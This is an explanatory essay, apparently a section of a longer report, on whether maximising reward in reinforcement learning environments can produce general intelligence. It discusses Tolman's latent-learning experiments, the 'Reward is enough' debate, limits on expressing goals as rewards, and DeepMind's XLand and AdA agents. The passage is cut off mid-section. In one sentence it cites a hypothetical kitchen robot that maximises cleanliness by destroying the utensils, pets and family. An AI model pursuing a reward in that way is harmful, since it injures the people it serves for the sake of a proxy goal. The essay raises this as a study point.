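# Limits of reward-only reinforcement learning environments for producing general intelligence

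## Reward, unrewarded experience and what counts as general ability

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a number, the reward. Designers decide what earns reward, such as winning a game or reaching the end of a maze, and the program has to learn how to get it. RL has produced programs that match or beat the best human players at Go and Stratego. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) also lists chip design and the control of fusion plasma among RL's successes.

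Some researchers hold that maximising reward in a rich enough environment will produce general intelligence, a view called the reward-is-enough hypothesis. Others hold that an agent with only reward to learn from misses experience that general learning needs, such as exploring without a goal, predicting what happens next, watching others and having a teacher. Psychologists had a version of this argument in the 1930s about rats in mazes, and a maze is still the easiest way to illustrate the disagreement.

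### Agents, rewards and returns

The learner in RL is an *agent*, and everything it interacts with is its *environment*. At each step, the agent receives an *observation*, which may reveal only part of the environment's true state, and chooses an *action*. It chooses according to its *policy*, usually a neural network that maps the observation to a probability for each possible action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *scalar reward*, which is a single number.

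Training adjusts the policy to raise the *expected discounted return*, the average over many attempts of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

Take a small maze with a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else, and set γ to 0.9. The shortest route takes twelve moves. An agent that follows it collects eleven zeros and then a 1, for a return of 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. An agent that loses four moves in a dead end gets 0.9¹⁵, about 0.21, and that difference is what pushes the policy towards the shorter route. (With γ at 1, both would score 1 and there would be no pressure to hurry.)

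Suppose two agents run out of time before they find the exit. One has paced up and down the first corridor, while the other has passed through nearly every junction. Both have a return of 0, so the training signal doesn't distinguish their experiences, even though the second agent received enough observations to work out most of the layout. A reward-driven agent uses observations as inputs to its policy, but it has no pressure to learn anything from them until it encounters a reward that depends on that learning.

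Designers can reduce the problem by giving reward more often. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of RL environments, contrasts dense rewards, which track progress along the way, with sparse ones, such as a win or loss at the end of a long game. Sparse reward makes it hard to work out which of many actions led to the outcome. But dense reward can mislead the agent. If designers reward the agent in the maze for every move that reduces its straight-line distance to the exit, it may settle in a dead end just across a wall from the exit.

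Luo and colleagues also distinguish the *environment* from the *task*. The environment consists of the possible states, the available actions and the rule for how actions change states. The task consists of the reward function, the starting positions, the discount factor and the time limit. One maze can therefore host many tasks, such as finding the exit, patrolling the corridors or avoiding traps. Unrewarded experience is valuable because what an agent observes about the corridors bears on all of these tasks, whereas the reward at the exit bears on only one. If the exit moves to another corner, the twelve-move policy is wrong, but knowledge of the layout is as useful as before.

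### Curiosity, prediction and transfer

An agent that gets no reward until it reaches the exit of a maze may never find the exit. Trying random actions helps in a small maze but hardly at all in a big one. Jiang and colleagues describe a better remedy, which is to have the agent seek out experiences that are novel or whose outcome is uncertain. Programmers often do this by adding an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent computes from its own experience. For example, the agent might get a bonus the first time it visits a corridor and almost nothing the tenth time. *Task reward* (also called extrinsic reward) is the reward designers define for a particular job.

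A curious agent of this sort still learns by maximising reward, often with the same algorithm used for task reward. The formalism doesn't distinguish the two kinds of reward, because by convention everything the agent cannot change at will counts as environment, including the machinery that computes its rewards. So a curious agent can be cited by defenders of reward as a success and by critics as evidence that task reward fell short. To avoid this ambiguity, "reward-only" here means that task reward is the only signal that drives learning.

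Prediction is a way of learning that needs no reward of either kind. At each step the agent predicts what it will observe next, compares the prediction with what it does observe, and corrects itself. A twelve-move walk through a maze gives twelve corrections whether or not it ends at an exit. A *world model* is a predictor that takes the agent's history and a proposed action and outputs the likely next observation. An agent with a world model can test routes in it before moving, and if the exit changes place, the agent only needs to find the new location. But a world model can't supply the goal an agent needs to choose between routes, so even an agent that predicts mazes perfectly must get its goals from another source.

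Models are often trained by prediction first, a stage called *pretraining*, and then on particular tasks. Large language models, for example, learn to predict the next word of an enormous body of text before anyone rewards them for answering questions well. The hope is for *transfer*, which means better performance or faster learning on tasks that were not part of the training. Transfer can also be negative, and Luo and colleagues use the term *interference* for cases where learning one task makes an agent worse at another.

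Jiang and colleagues argue that under both methods, an agent that learns from a fixed source eventually runs out of new things to learn, and that switching from reward to prediction would not help. A fixed collection of text is incomplete and goes stale, so an assistant that learns only from it will fall behind the news and the products its users ask about. A fixed simulator has the same defect. The dungeon game NetHack generates a new layout for every attempt, but always within the limits that its designers programmed.

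### Tolman and Honzik's rats

When Edward Tolman was a psychologist at Berkeley, many of his colleagues thought learning was the strengthening of links between stimulus and response. Some held that reward strengthened these links, so that when a rat found food soon after a correct turn, the link behind that turn grew stronger. This is close to reward-only RL. If animals learned only this way, a rat that never found food in a maze should not learn the maze.

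In 1930 Tolman and C. H. Honzik put this to the test with hungry rats and a maze of fourteen T-shaped units. Swinging doors and curtains kept the rats from seeing past the next choice, as UCF's *Psych in Real Life*, a teaching page on the experiment, explains. Each rat ran once a day. Some rats found food at the end every day and some never did. A late-food group found nothing for ten days, and then found food from day 11 onwards. These are the approximate average numbers of wrong turns in UCF's graphs:

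| Day | Food every day | Food from day 11 | No food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 6 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| 11 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 12 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| 15 | almost none | almost none | 16 |

The late-food rats made their day 11 errors before reaching the food, so that row still describes animals with no reason to expect any. After one meal, their errors fell from about 16 to about 5. The rats rewarded every day had needed eleven runs to get that low. H. C. Blodgett had found the same sudden drop with a simpler maze a year earlier and called it *latent learning*, meaning learning that does not appear in behaviour until the animal has a use for it.

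The exact counts deserve some caution. Tufts' *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* plots the same three groups by average time over 22 days and doesn't mention errors. Accounts also differ on how the late-food rats finished. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook caption, they drew level with the regularly rewarded rats. According to Ormrod (2008), in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, they overtook them. If they did, then ten days of unrewarded wandering led to better performance than the same time spent running for food, which would be remarkable. But Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, another caption, states only that they "seem to make fewer errors", and the argument requires only that they drew level overnight.

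The experiment is weaker evidence about reward in general. The rats without food also improved, from about 30 errors to 16, and leaving the maze at the end of each run may have rewarded them. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and objected to their common claim that such experiments show unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. The objection seems fair, but the experiment still supports a narrower conclusion, that the rats did not need food at the goal to learn the way there. Since food was the task reward, this is a counterexample to the idea that animals learn only from task reward.

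A later experiment by Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt at the University of Iowa is in some ways more to the point. They used a maze in the shape of a Y, with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right, and ran rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty, twice a day to each side for a week. Then they made half of the rats hungry and half thirsty. On the first test run the hungry rats went left more often than right, and the thirsty rats went right more often than left. The same week of exploration had prepared the animals for two different tasks, and neither had mattered to them while they explored. (Here too there was a mild reward, a return to a cage with other rats, but it was the same on both sides and so can't explain the difference.)

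Tolman proposed that rats build a *cognitive map*, an internal layout of the maze that lets them work out new routes. Latent learning is consistent with such a map but doesn't require one, since a rat could also learn the turns one by one. The claim that rats use a map rested partly on a separate 1946 experiment, in which rats found their usual alley blocked and had eighteen others to choose from. Ormrod reports that they most often chose the alley that led most directly towards the food. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a 2026 meta-analysis, covers 46 experiments from twelve studies that tried to repeat this experiment, and only a few found the original effect. Other evidence supports cognitive maps, but the shortcut experiment is weak evidence for them.

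### Looking for latent learning in language models

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, tried to reproduce Tolman's pattern in language models. In the usual rewarded training, a model writes several answers to a mathematics question, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. In the unrewarded phase, the researchers dropped the scoring and treated every answer as equally good, so training made whatever the model had just written more likely, within limits on how much the model could change.

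Surprisingly, unrewarded training, with no answers checked, raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, from 9.4 to 22.3 across six mathematics benchmarks. Rewarded training alone raised it to 40.6, and an unrewarded phase followed by a rewarded one raised it to 41.3. Across the six models compared, the two-phase schedule scored 0.4 to 3.1 points higher than rewarded training alone.

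Those margins are small. The largest is for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and most of it comes from five extra problems on two small competition sets. The comparison with rats is also looser than the paper's title suggests. A rat in a new maze encounters corridors it has never seen, whereas the model in its unrewarded phase had only the questions and its own answers, so any gain must have come largely from making better use of what it had already learned in pretraining. Xiong and colleagues offer a proof that the procedure should improve performance, but it assumes that the model's drift from its starting point already favours the better words, which is most of what needs explaining.

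### Measuring generality

An agent can do very well in its training environment while learning little that is useful elsewhere. Luo and colleagues describe agents with superhuman scores on one benchmark that fail badly after minor changes to the environment. Testing on unseen tasks can help detect this problem, but an unseen task might be a new maze from the same generator, a new goal in a familiar maze, or a problem that isn't a maze at all. Success on one of these doesn't imply success on the others.

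*Latent learning* (2025) contains a careful version of the new-goal test, modeled on Tolman's rat experiments. An agent moves through a grid maze and can see only the five-by-five patch of squares around it. The maze holds twenty objects. During training, the agent is sent to fifteen of them and passes the other five many times without ever having to go to them. It is then tested on reaching those five. It should do well if it learned where everything was, and badly if it learned only routes to its fifteen destinations. The paper's subtitle names episodic memory as a possible aid. This is a store of past experiences that an agent can consult in addition to what its network learned in training.

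Jiang and colleagues propose a relative definition for comparing whole systems instead of defining general intelligence outright. Given a set of tasks and a passing mark, model A is more general than model B, relative to that set, if A passes more of the tasks than B and does at least as well as B on the tasks that B passes.

Suppose there are four maze tasks and the passing mark is 50 out of 100. Agent B scores 90 at finding the exit and fails the rest. Agent A scores 90 at finding the exit, 70 at patrolling, 60 at fetching water and 20 at avoiding traps. Under the definition, A is more general. But if A scored 85 at finding the exit, neither agent would be more general than the other. A would still pass three tasks to B's one, but it would no longer match B on the one task B passes. By the same standard, a program that can do a thousand things is not more general than a chess engine that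 beats it at chess, provided chess is in the set of tasks. Most people would find that too strict, and in practice researchers often report an average score or count the tasks passed.

How general a system appears depends largely on the choice of tasks. Jiang and colleagues include the tasks that people do, would do or would benefit from, a far broader set than any collection of mazes can test. Their definition also doesn't consider how a model acquired its abilities, so a system trained separately on every task in the set could count as highly general without any transfer between tasks. Testing whether some kind of experience produces general ability therefore requires held-out tasks as well as a wide set, and a comparison with an agent that lacked that experience.

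## The claim that reward is enough, and the objections to it

The best-known case for reward is *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), by four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The paper proposes that every ability people associate with intelligence serves to maximise reward. If that is right, an agent that became very good at collecting reward in a complicated enough world would have to learn to see, plan, talk and deal with others, even if nobody set out to teach it those things.

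### One reward, many abilities

Suppose a squirrel's only reward is the absence of hunger. To stay fed through the winter, it has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them on wet branches, choose where to bury them and remember the places. It also has to bluff about those places so that other squirrels don't steal the nuts. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would likewise need perception to tell clean forks from dirty ones, language to predict a mess from what people say, and enough social skill to persuade young children to make less of it.

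Silver and colleagues think almost any reward would be enough to produce general intelligence. Their most extreme example is an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. At first it needs to recognise pebbles and find its way to beaches. To collect more, it would have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually set up a pebble-collecting corporation. The agent needs this variety of abilities because the world is complex, even though the reward is trivial.

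They apply the same reasoning to abilities that researchers usually study as separate problems:

- **Perception.** The cost of mistaking a crocodile for a log depends on whether the agent is swimming. A reward for survival takes account of this, whereas a score for labelling pictures correctly does not.
- **Social intelligence.** Other agents are part of the environment, and an agent that can anticipate and influence them will usually collect more reward.
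- **Language.** An agent that understands a warning avoids harm, and one that can negotiate for food eats better. No fixed body of text contains the right words for controlling a new disease, so some language has to come from experience.
- **Imitation.** A baby watching its mother has no record of her muscle movements. It has to work out which of its own movements correspond to hers, and which of her habits are worth copying.

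Silver and colleagues' main evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go from reward alone. The reward was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier Go researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned all of them together, and the same algorithm also learned chess and shogi. Silver and colleagues admit that these games are far narrower than anything an animal faces.

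The argument claims both that an agent which maximised reward in a rich world would have these abilities and that an agent learning by trial and error will acquire them. Silver and colleagues offer the second claim as a conjecture. They give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that learning will fail in some environments. An agent trained to collect pebbles may therefore never learn to run a corporation, even if the best possible pebble collector would run one.

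Critics raise three main objections. The *expressiveness objection* is that one number can't represent everything an agent should pursue. The *information objection* is that one number carries too little information to learn from. The *missing-experience objection* is that reward-only environments lack events and partners that general learning needs.

### Two objectives and one number

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that reward can drive intelligence but deny that a single number, or scalar, is adequate. They propose a *vector reward*, a list with one number for each objective. Silver and colleagues had said that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that there are sensible compromises that no choice of weights will select.

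To see why, suppose a family wants its kitchen robot to be both thorough and quiet. The robot has three possible daily routines, which the family scores out of 10:

| Routine | Cleanliness | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Scrub all day | 10 | 0 |
| Stay in the cupboard | 0 | 10 |
| Clean after meals | 4 | 4 |

If cleanliness has a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and quiet has a weight of 1 − w, then scrubbing all day earns 10w, staying in the cupboard earns 10(1 − w), and cleaning after meals always earns 4. Scrubbing earns at least 5 when w is at least a half, and staying in the cupboard earns more than 5 when w is less than a half. Cleaning after meals therefore never earns the most under any fixed weighting, although it is probably the only routine the family could live with.

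A fixed weighting of the two scores fails in this example, but a scalar reward can still work. If the family cared only about long-run averages, the robot could toss a coin each morning to choose between scrubbing and the cupboard. It would average 5 on both counts, which beats 4, but every day would be a bad one. A designer who cares about single days can instead set the reward each evening to the lower of the robot's two scores. The three routines then earn 0, 0 and 4, so the robot cleans after meals. This reward is still one number, but it now depends on the whole day, so the robot has to keep track of how the day has gone.

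Even this repair does not work for some preferences. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a lexicographic ordering, in which one objective always comes first and the other only breaks ties. If safety strictly comes before speed, no weight on safety is high enough, because a large gain in speed will always outweigh a small enough reduction in the risk of an accident. Few people's goals are this strict, though, since even people who put safety first accept the risk of driving to work.

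A vector reward also gives the agent more information. If the family has a baby and now wants quiet above all, a robot that has recorded cleanliness and quiet separately can switch routines at once, while one that has seen only the combined number has to learn again. Vamplew and colleagues think this matters most for transfer to new tasks, but they concede that scalar reward is enough for learning, knowledge and imitation.

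### What a Markov reward can express

The formal results concern *Markov rewards*, the standard kind in RL, which depend only on the agent's current situation and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. Singh and Precup, two of the four people who wrote *Reward is enough*, also co-wrote this paper.

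One of its examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, so four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. A reward that makes all four optimal must make every direction optimal on every square, so an agent that zigzags is optimal too. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) makes a similar point about rock-paper-scissors, where no Markov reward makes playing each move with equal probability the only optimal policy.

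Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that takes a task and an environment and either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random tasks in small environments and found some inexpressible tasks in nearly every setting they tried, so the problem isn't confined to contrived cases. They proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without having one that works in both, which is a problem for anyone who wants a single reward for a general agent.

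Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between histories, and show that a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

1. **Completeness.** The agent prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them.
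2. **Transitivity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
3. **Independence.** Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
4. **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

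When all five hold, the value u of a history that begins with step t and continues with h is

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

This is the discounted return again, except that the discount can vary from step to step. The same-direction task breaks the fifth axiom, which allows a first step to shrink a preference but never to reverse it. In that task, moving left is better than moving right after a move left, but worse after a move right.

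Allowing the reward to depend on memory solves this problem. The first four axioms alone guarantee a reward that depends on the whole history, and the same-direction task only requires remembering the last move and rewarding the agent for repeating it. A real agent may be unable to store a full history, but the obstacle here is what the reward can depend on, and a reward made of several numbers would have the same limitation if its memory were equally short.

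Goals with constraints are harder to express as a reward. Suppose a taxi should be as fast as possible while using no more than 10 units of energy on average. Route A has a speed of 5 and uses 10 units. Route B has a speed of 8 but uses 12 units, which is over the limit, so A is better. Now suppose the taxi splits its trips evenly between one of these routes and a slow route C, which has a speed of 1 and uses 4 units. A with C averages a speed of 3 for 7 units, while B with C averages 4.5 for 8 units. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the one with B is better. This reversal violates independence, so no standard reward captures the goal.

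One can reply that such goals are irrational, but the axioms are also open to dispute. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the completeness axiom rules out values that people can't compare, and some philosophers believe happiness and justice are such values. They recommend keeping reward but staying open to other ways of describing goals.

The theorems address the older *reward hypothesis*, which Sutton also proposed and which holds that reward can express every goal. They do not refute the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which requires only that pursuing some reward produces intelligence. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles could be highly intelligent even if no reward could express justice. The expressiveness objection bears more on whether people could direct such an agent towards what they want than on whether it would be intelligent.

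### Too little information, or the wrong experience

Another objection is that reward carries too little information for an agent to learn general knowledge from it. A win or loss at the end of a long game provides at most one bit, far less than the observations the agent receives during the game.

Silver and colleagues reply that a good agent needn't learn from the reward alone. It can learn to estimate future reward from what it observes, which gives it feedback at every step. It can also predict its observations and plan with those predictions, or learn by watching other agents. This answer is reasonable, but it is a large concession, because much of the agent's learning then comes from prediction, even though reward remains its objective. Such an agent is not reward-only, so someone could accept all of *Reward is enough* and still think that task reward is a poor training signal.

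The missing-experience objection is about what the environment contains. Silver and colleagues accept that friends, teachers, toys and libraries shape what a person learns, but they doubt that intelligence depends on the specifics, since human brains develop sophisticated abilities in every culture. But every culture has language and adults who look after children, so cultural variety is little evidence about what would happen in a world with neither. Some critics argue directly from infancy.

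Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a more general version of the worry in 2020. Ngo's *easy paths* hypothesis is that many environments would lead a learning system to general intelligence. His *hard paths* hypothesis is that such environments are rare, and most systems get stuck with narrow skills. An environment can be a hard path even if general intelligence would earn the highest reward in it, because training improves an agent in small steps and there may be no series of rewarding steps that leads there. Silver and colleagues leave open this question of whether an agent would learn what maximises its reward.

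Ngo's main evidence is the history of AI. Researchers once expected chess, Go and StarCraft to require general intelligence, but a narrow skill was enough for each. Human evolution produced general intelligence without a designer, which shows that a path exists. Ngo points out that this is weak evidence of how common such paths are, because any being able to ask the question must live in a world where evolution succeeded. Large social groups, long childhoods, teaching and dexterous fingers may all have been necessary for general intelligence to evolve.

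The writer Gwern Branwen replied that environments were not the bottleneck. Branwen argued that nobody had failed at Go because they lacked a good simulator. Researchers had not yet mastered the standard set of 57 Atari games with one agent, so more games would have helped little, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had not completed one full pass through its training text. Ngo answered that unsolved environments can still be the wrong ones, and asked whether researchers with 10,000 times the computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future would know what to train on. That seems a fair answer, though Ngo also agreed that GPT-3's breadth was evidence that the choice of environment matters less than the hard paths hypothesis suggests.

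### Circularity, and where new behaviour comes from

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, argues that the hypothesis is circular. Silver and colleagues describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence by reward maximisation. Roitblat compares this to the character in Molière who says opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

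The charge of circularity is only partly right. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a designer can produce almost any behaviour by rewarding it, such as by rewarding an agent for each grammatical sentence. But they make the stronger claim that language would appear in an agent rewarded for something else. That claim isn't circular, because it has possible counterexamples. For example, Glukhov (2022) observes in *Reward is not enough* that a kitchen robot could maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. Such a robot would never need the social skill to persuade children to be tidy.

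Roitblat's charge is stronger against what the paper says about environments. Silver and colleagues write that if an environment requires social intelligence, reward maximisation will produce it, which is close to true by definition. They give no independent test of when an environment is rich enough, and they accept that a good agent may need algorithms nobody has discovered. If an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles never learns to talk, a defender can always say that the environment wasn't rich enough or the algorithm wasn't good enough. The hypothesis is therefore very hard to refute, and experiments can test only narrower claims about particular agents in particular environments.

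Roitblat also argues that reward can only select among actions the agent can already take. A mouse in a cave doesn't learn to fly and navigate by sonar, however useful that would be. People gave AlphaZero the legal moves, the rules and the method of searching ahead, so Roitblat credits much of its success to its designers.

This is correct about basic actions, but it limits an agent less than it seems to, because new behaviour can come from new combinations of old actions. A keyboard has about a hundred keys, and every computer program can be typed on it. The real difficulty is again exploration, because an agent can't be rewarded for a combination it never tries. Roitblat's point about representation is stronger. A general agent should be able to work out for itself how to describe a problem, and AlphaZero's designers did that for it. MuZero, its successor, partly addressed this by learning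 its own model of what its moves would lead to.

### Silver and Sutton's present position

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) still hold that agents will surpass people by learning from their own experience. But they concede that agents trained in simulators never progressed from closed problems with one precise reward to the open-ended problems of the real world. Training on human text gave AI the breadth that game-playing agents lacked, but Silver and Sutton argue that a system that imitates people can't go far beyond what people already know.

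In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton want future agents to learn continuously over months or years, act in the world as well as in conversation, and plan with a world model. They also want *grounded* rewards, which measure the consequences of an action. For example, a report from someone who ate a cake is a grounded reward, even though it comes from a person, whereas a rating from an expert who only read the recipe reflects the expert's expectations.

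Silver and Sutton accept that one fixed reward doesn't look suitable for an assistant that people can direct. They suggest using a neural network to choose a reward that suits the user. The reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps for someone who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for someone learning Spanish. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would correct the network over time. The reward is still a single number, so the theorems about Markov rewards still apply, but the proposal addresses the objection that a scalar commits the agent to one permanent trade-off.

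Both men have since founded companies. Silver started Ineffable Intelligence in 2026. In July of that year, Sutton and Khurram Javed, a former student, left Keen Technologies to start Oak Lab, which aims to build an agent that keeps learning on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. In *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, Constantin (2026) quotes Sutton as calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient".

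The lab takes its name from OaK, an architecture that Sutton had already presented in talks. As the abstract in NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* describes it, the agent repeats five steps, which are easiest to follow in a maze:

1. It constructs a *feature*, some pattern in its experience that it can detect, such as standing next to a door.
2. It sets itself the *subtask* of making that feature occur.
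3. It learns an *option*, a routine for accomplishing the subtask, such as a way of reaching the nearest door.
4. It learns a *model* of the option, which predicts where the routine will leave it and what reward it will collect on the way.
5. It *plans* with these models, and so can think in terms of doors instead of single steps.

The agent invents the problem of reaching doors itself, without a designer rewarding it for doing so, and what it learns by solving that problem may be useful for many later goals. OaK still has an overall reward to maximise, but it is not a reward-only system, and its design is consistent with much of what critics say about the need for other sources of learning. Sutton disagrees with them mainly about who should supply the subproblems.

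In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two say that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so engineers can't prepare an agent in advance for everything it will meet. Javed accepts agents practising in simulators if the agents build and correct the simulators themselves. He also expects agents to learn from human culture as part of their experience. Sutton calls learning from others "extremely important", but denies that school-style instruction is the essence of intelligence.

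They also have a reply to Roitblat's point about selection. Ordinary training starts a network with random connections and gradually uses up that variety. Their method, *continual backpropagation*, keeps adding random units, and training selects the useful ones.

OaK remains largely a plan. Sutton says the field has no example of an agent that learns a model and then plans with it. Javed's narrower claim, that no agent does this with abstractions it discovered for itself, is easier to defend, because MuZero already plans with a learned model. Asked whether the project is too ambitious, Sutton says he and his colleagues have "a vision and inklings" of how to carry out the steps.

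## XLand: training on millions of rewarded games

One way to test the reward-is-enough hypothesis is to make the environment much richer and see what an agent can learn from task reward. DeepMind made the most ambitious attempt of this kind with XLand, a simulated 3D world that generates its own games. AlphaZero had to learn each new game from scratch, but Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, set out to train an agent that could play games it had never seen, without using any human examples.

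### How XLand makes a game

Every task in XLand combines a world, a goal for each player and a policy for each of the other players.

A program builds each world from floor tiles at different heights, joined by ramps, and scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours over it. A nine-by-nine-tile world has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts. Each player carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other sends an object or a rival back to its starting point.

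Goals use four relations: near, on, seeing and holding. Applied to the objects, floors and players, these give 212 conditions, such as "the purple sphere is near the opponent". A goal can join conditions with "and" and offer alternatives with "or". For example, a player might have to hold the purple sphere while near the yellow cube, or else see the opponent while standing on the orange floor. If each condition counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, the reward at each step is

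max( min(hold sphere, near cube), min(see opponent, on orange floor) )

A player who holds the sphere far from the cube but sees the opponent from the orange floor gets max(min(1, 0), min(1, 1)) = 1 for that step. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so the highest possible score is 900.

The agent receives an image from its own viewpoint and a description of its goal. It doesn't receive the other players' goals or its own reward, so it has to work out from the image whether it has succeeded. A game's difficulty depends heavily on the other players. For example, fetching a sphere is easy when the other player stands still and much harder when that player wants the same sphere.

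### Choosing tasks and training successors

Most randomly generated tasks are useless for training, because the agent earns either no reward at all or nearly all there is.

XLand tests each candidate task before using it. The agent and a player that acts at random each play the task ten times. The task goes into training only if the agent rarely gets a high score but reliably beats the random player, and the random player does badly. Suppose a high score means more than 450 points, and the agent has to beat the random player by at least 2. If the agent earns about 40 points and the random player earns none, the agent will train on that task. XLand would reject the task as too hard for now if the agent earned 0, or as too easy if it earned 700.

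The thresholds also change during training. Several agents train side by side with different thresholds. When one clearly outperforms another on a separate set of games, a copy of it with slightly altered thresholds replaces the weaker agent.

XLand is a practical answer to Ngo's worry that there may be no series of rewarding steps leading to general intelligence. Its designers made a space of games in which small changes to a task usually change its difficulty only slightly, then used a program to find the next step.

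DeepMind trained five generations of agents in this way. The first two earned reward for *changing* whether their goal held. For example, an agent earned reward for bringing a sphere to a cube, then for separating them, then for bringing them back together. This got agents to handle objects, which ordinary reward discourages because moving something might end a rewarding state. Later generations earned the ordinary reward.

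From the second generation onwards, each new agent also had a teacher, the best agent of the previous generation. For the first 4 billion steps, training pushed the new agent's action probabilities towards the teacher's, a technique called *distillation*. The new agent then trained without the teacher and could overtake it. The old agent remained as an opponent, so later generations faced stronger competition.

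Without task selection and the early reward for changing things, agents learned no meaningful behaviour. In a later test that removed only task selection, performance fell by about 65%. XLand is therefore evidence about reward combined with a carefully managed series of tasks.

XLand's agents also learned from a signal other than reward. Their network had to predict which conditions in the goal currently held, and the simulator supplied the correct answers. This probably helped the agents recognise success. Distillation departs less from reward-only training, because the teachers had also learned in XLand and added no outside knowledge.

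### Results on new games

DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that each final-generation agent trained for 200 billion steps and played 3.4 million different tasks, made from about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. At XLand's normal speed, that much play would take about 845 years.

Stooke and colleagues tested the agents on 1,678 new pairings of a world and a game, each with seven different sets of co-players. They excluded these games, and versions of them with the colours swapped, from training. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the tasks, and the researchers concluded that the rest were impossible even for a person. Some required the agent to make an opponent pick something up.

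Earning "some reward" is a weak test, because an agent passes if it is rewarded on just one step out of 900. DeepMind also used a stricter test, comparing the agent with the best mix of agents it had already trained. The final agent's median score across games was 112% of that benchmark, and its 10th-percentile score was 82%. These figures show broad competence relative to other agents, but they don't compare the agent with people.

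The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agent scored nothing on six of them:

- **Moving another player.** Three of the six required this. In the easiest, the other player simply followed the agent, which only had to walk to the right floor. It never did, because it didn't experiment with how the other player would respond.
- **Using objects to get somewhere.** In one task the agent had to cross a wide gap, and it fell in and couldn't get out. No training world had contained a place with no way out. In another, it had to climb to a higher floor.
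- **Finding an indirect route.** The agent could see a cube but couldn't walk straight to it.

According to the paper's abstract, the agent scored on every evaluation level a person could solve, but this is true only of the automatically generated levels. The task with the follower was solvable, since the agent learned it after half an hour of extra training.

Some of the successes are also less impressive than they look. In one world without ramps, the agent threw objects around until a slab landed against a higher floor, then froze the slab and walked up it. DeepMind concedes that such behaviour often appears accidental. Still, trying things until something works is a useful habit in an unfamiliar game, and the agent developed it without being directly rewarded for it.

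The best evidence of transfer comes from that extra training. On a selection of the handwritten tasks, the agent initially earned 39% of the maximum conceivable reward. After 100 million more steps on each task, it earned 77%. Agents trained from scratch for the same number of steps averaged 9% and mostly earned nothing. The agent's earlier training, which was 2,000 times as long, had clearly made new XLand tasks much easier to learn.

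### AdA and learning within minutes

XLand's agents had one attempt at each game. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's next agent, AdA (short for Adaptive Agent), which gets several attempts and remembers the earlier ones. Its training environment adds rules that change how objects behave. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close to each other. The agent may not know the rule in advance.

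Suppose AdA has to hold a purple cube and can't find one. In its first trial it tries combining objects, and a wrong combination may destroy something it needs. After 10 to 40 seconds the world resets, but AdA keeps its memory, so it can go straight to the right pair in the next trial. During training it gets one to six trials per task. When researchers test it on new tasks, its network no longer changes, so any improvement from trial to trial comes from memory.

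On new tasks written by hand, AdA adapted within minutes, about as quickly as trained human players. It learned to explore without a bonus for curiosity, which is good evidence for one part of the reward-is-enough hypothesis, that task reward alone can teach an agent to explore. A first trial spent experimenting may bring no reward, but it can raise the reward from later trials. However, this works only if training includes many tasks in which exploring soon leads to more reward.

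DeepMind also varied the parts of the system to find out which ones mattered:

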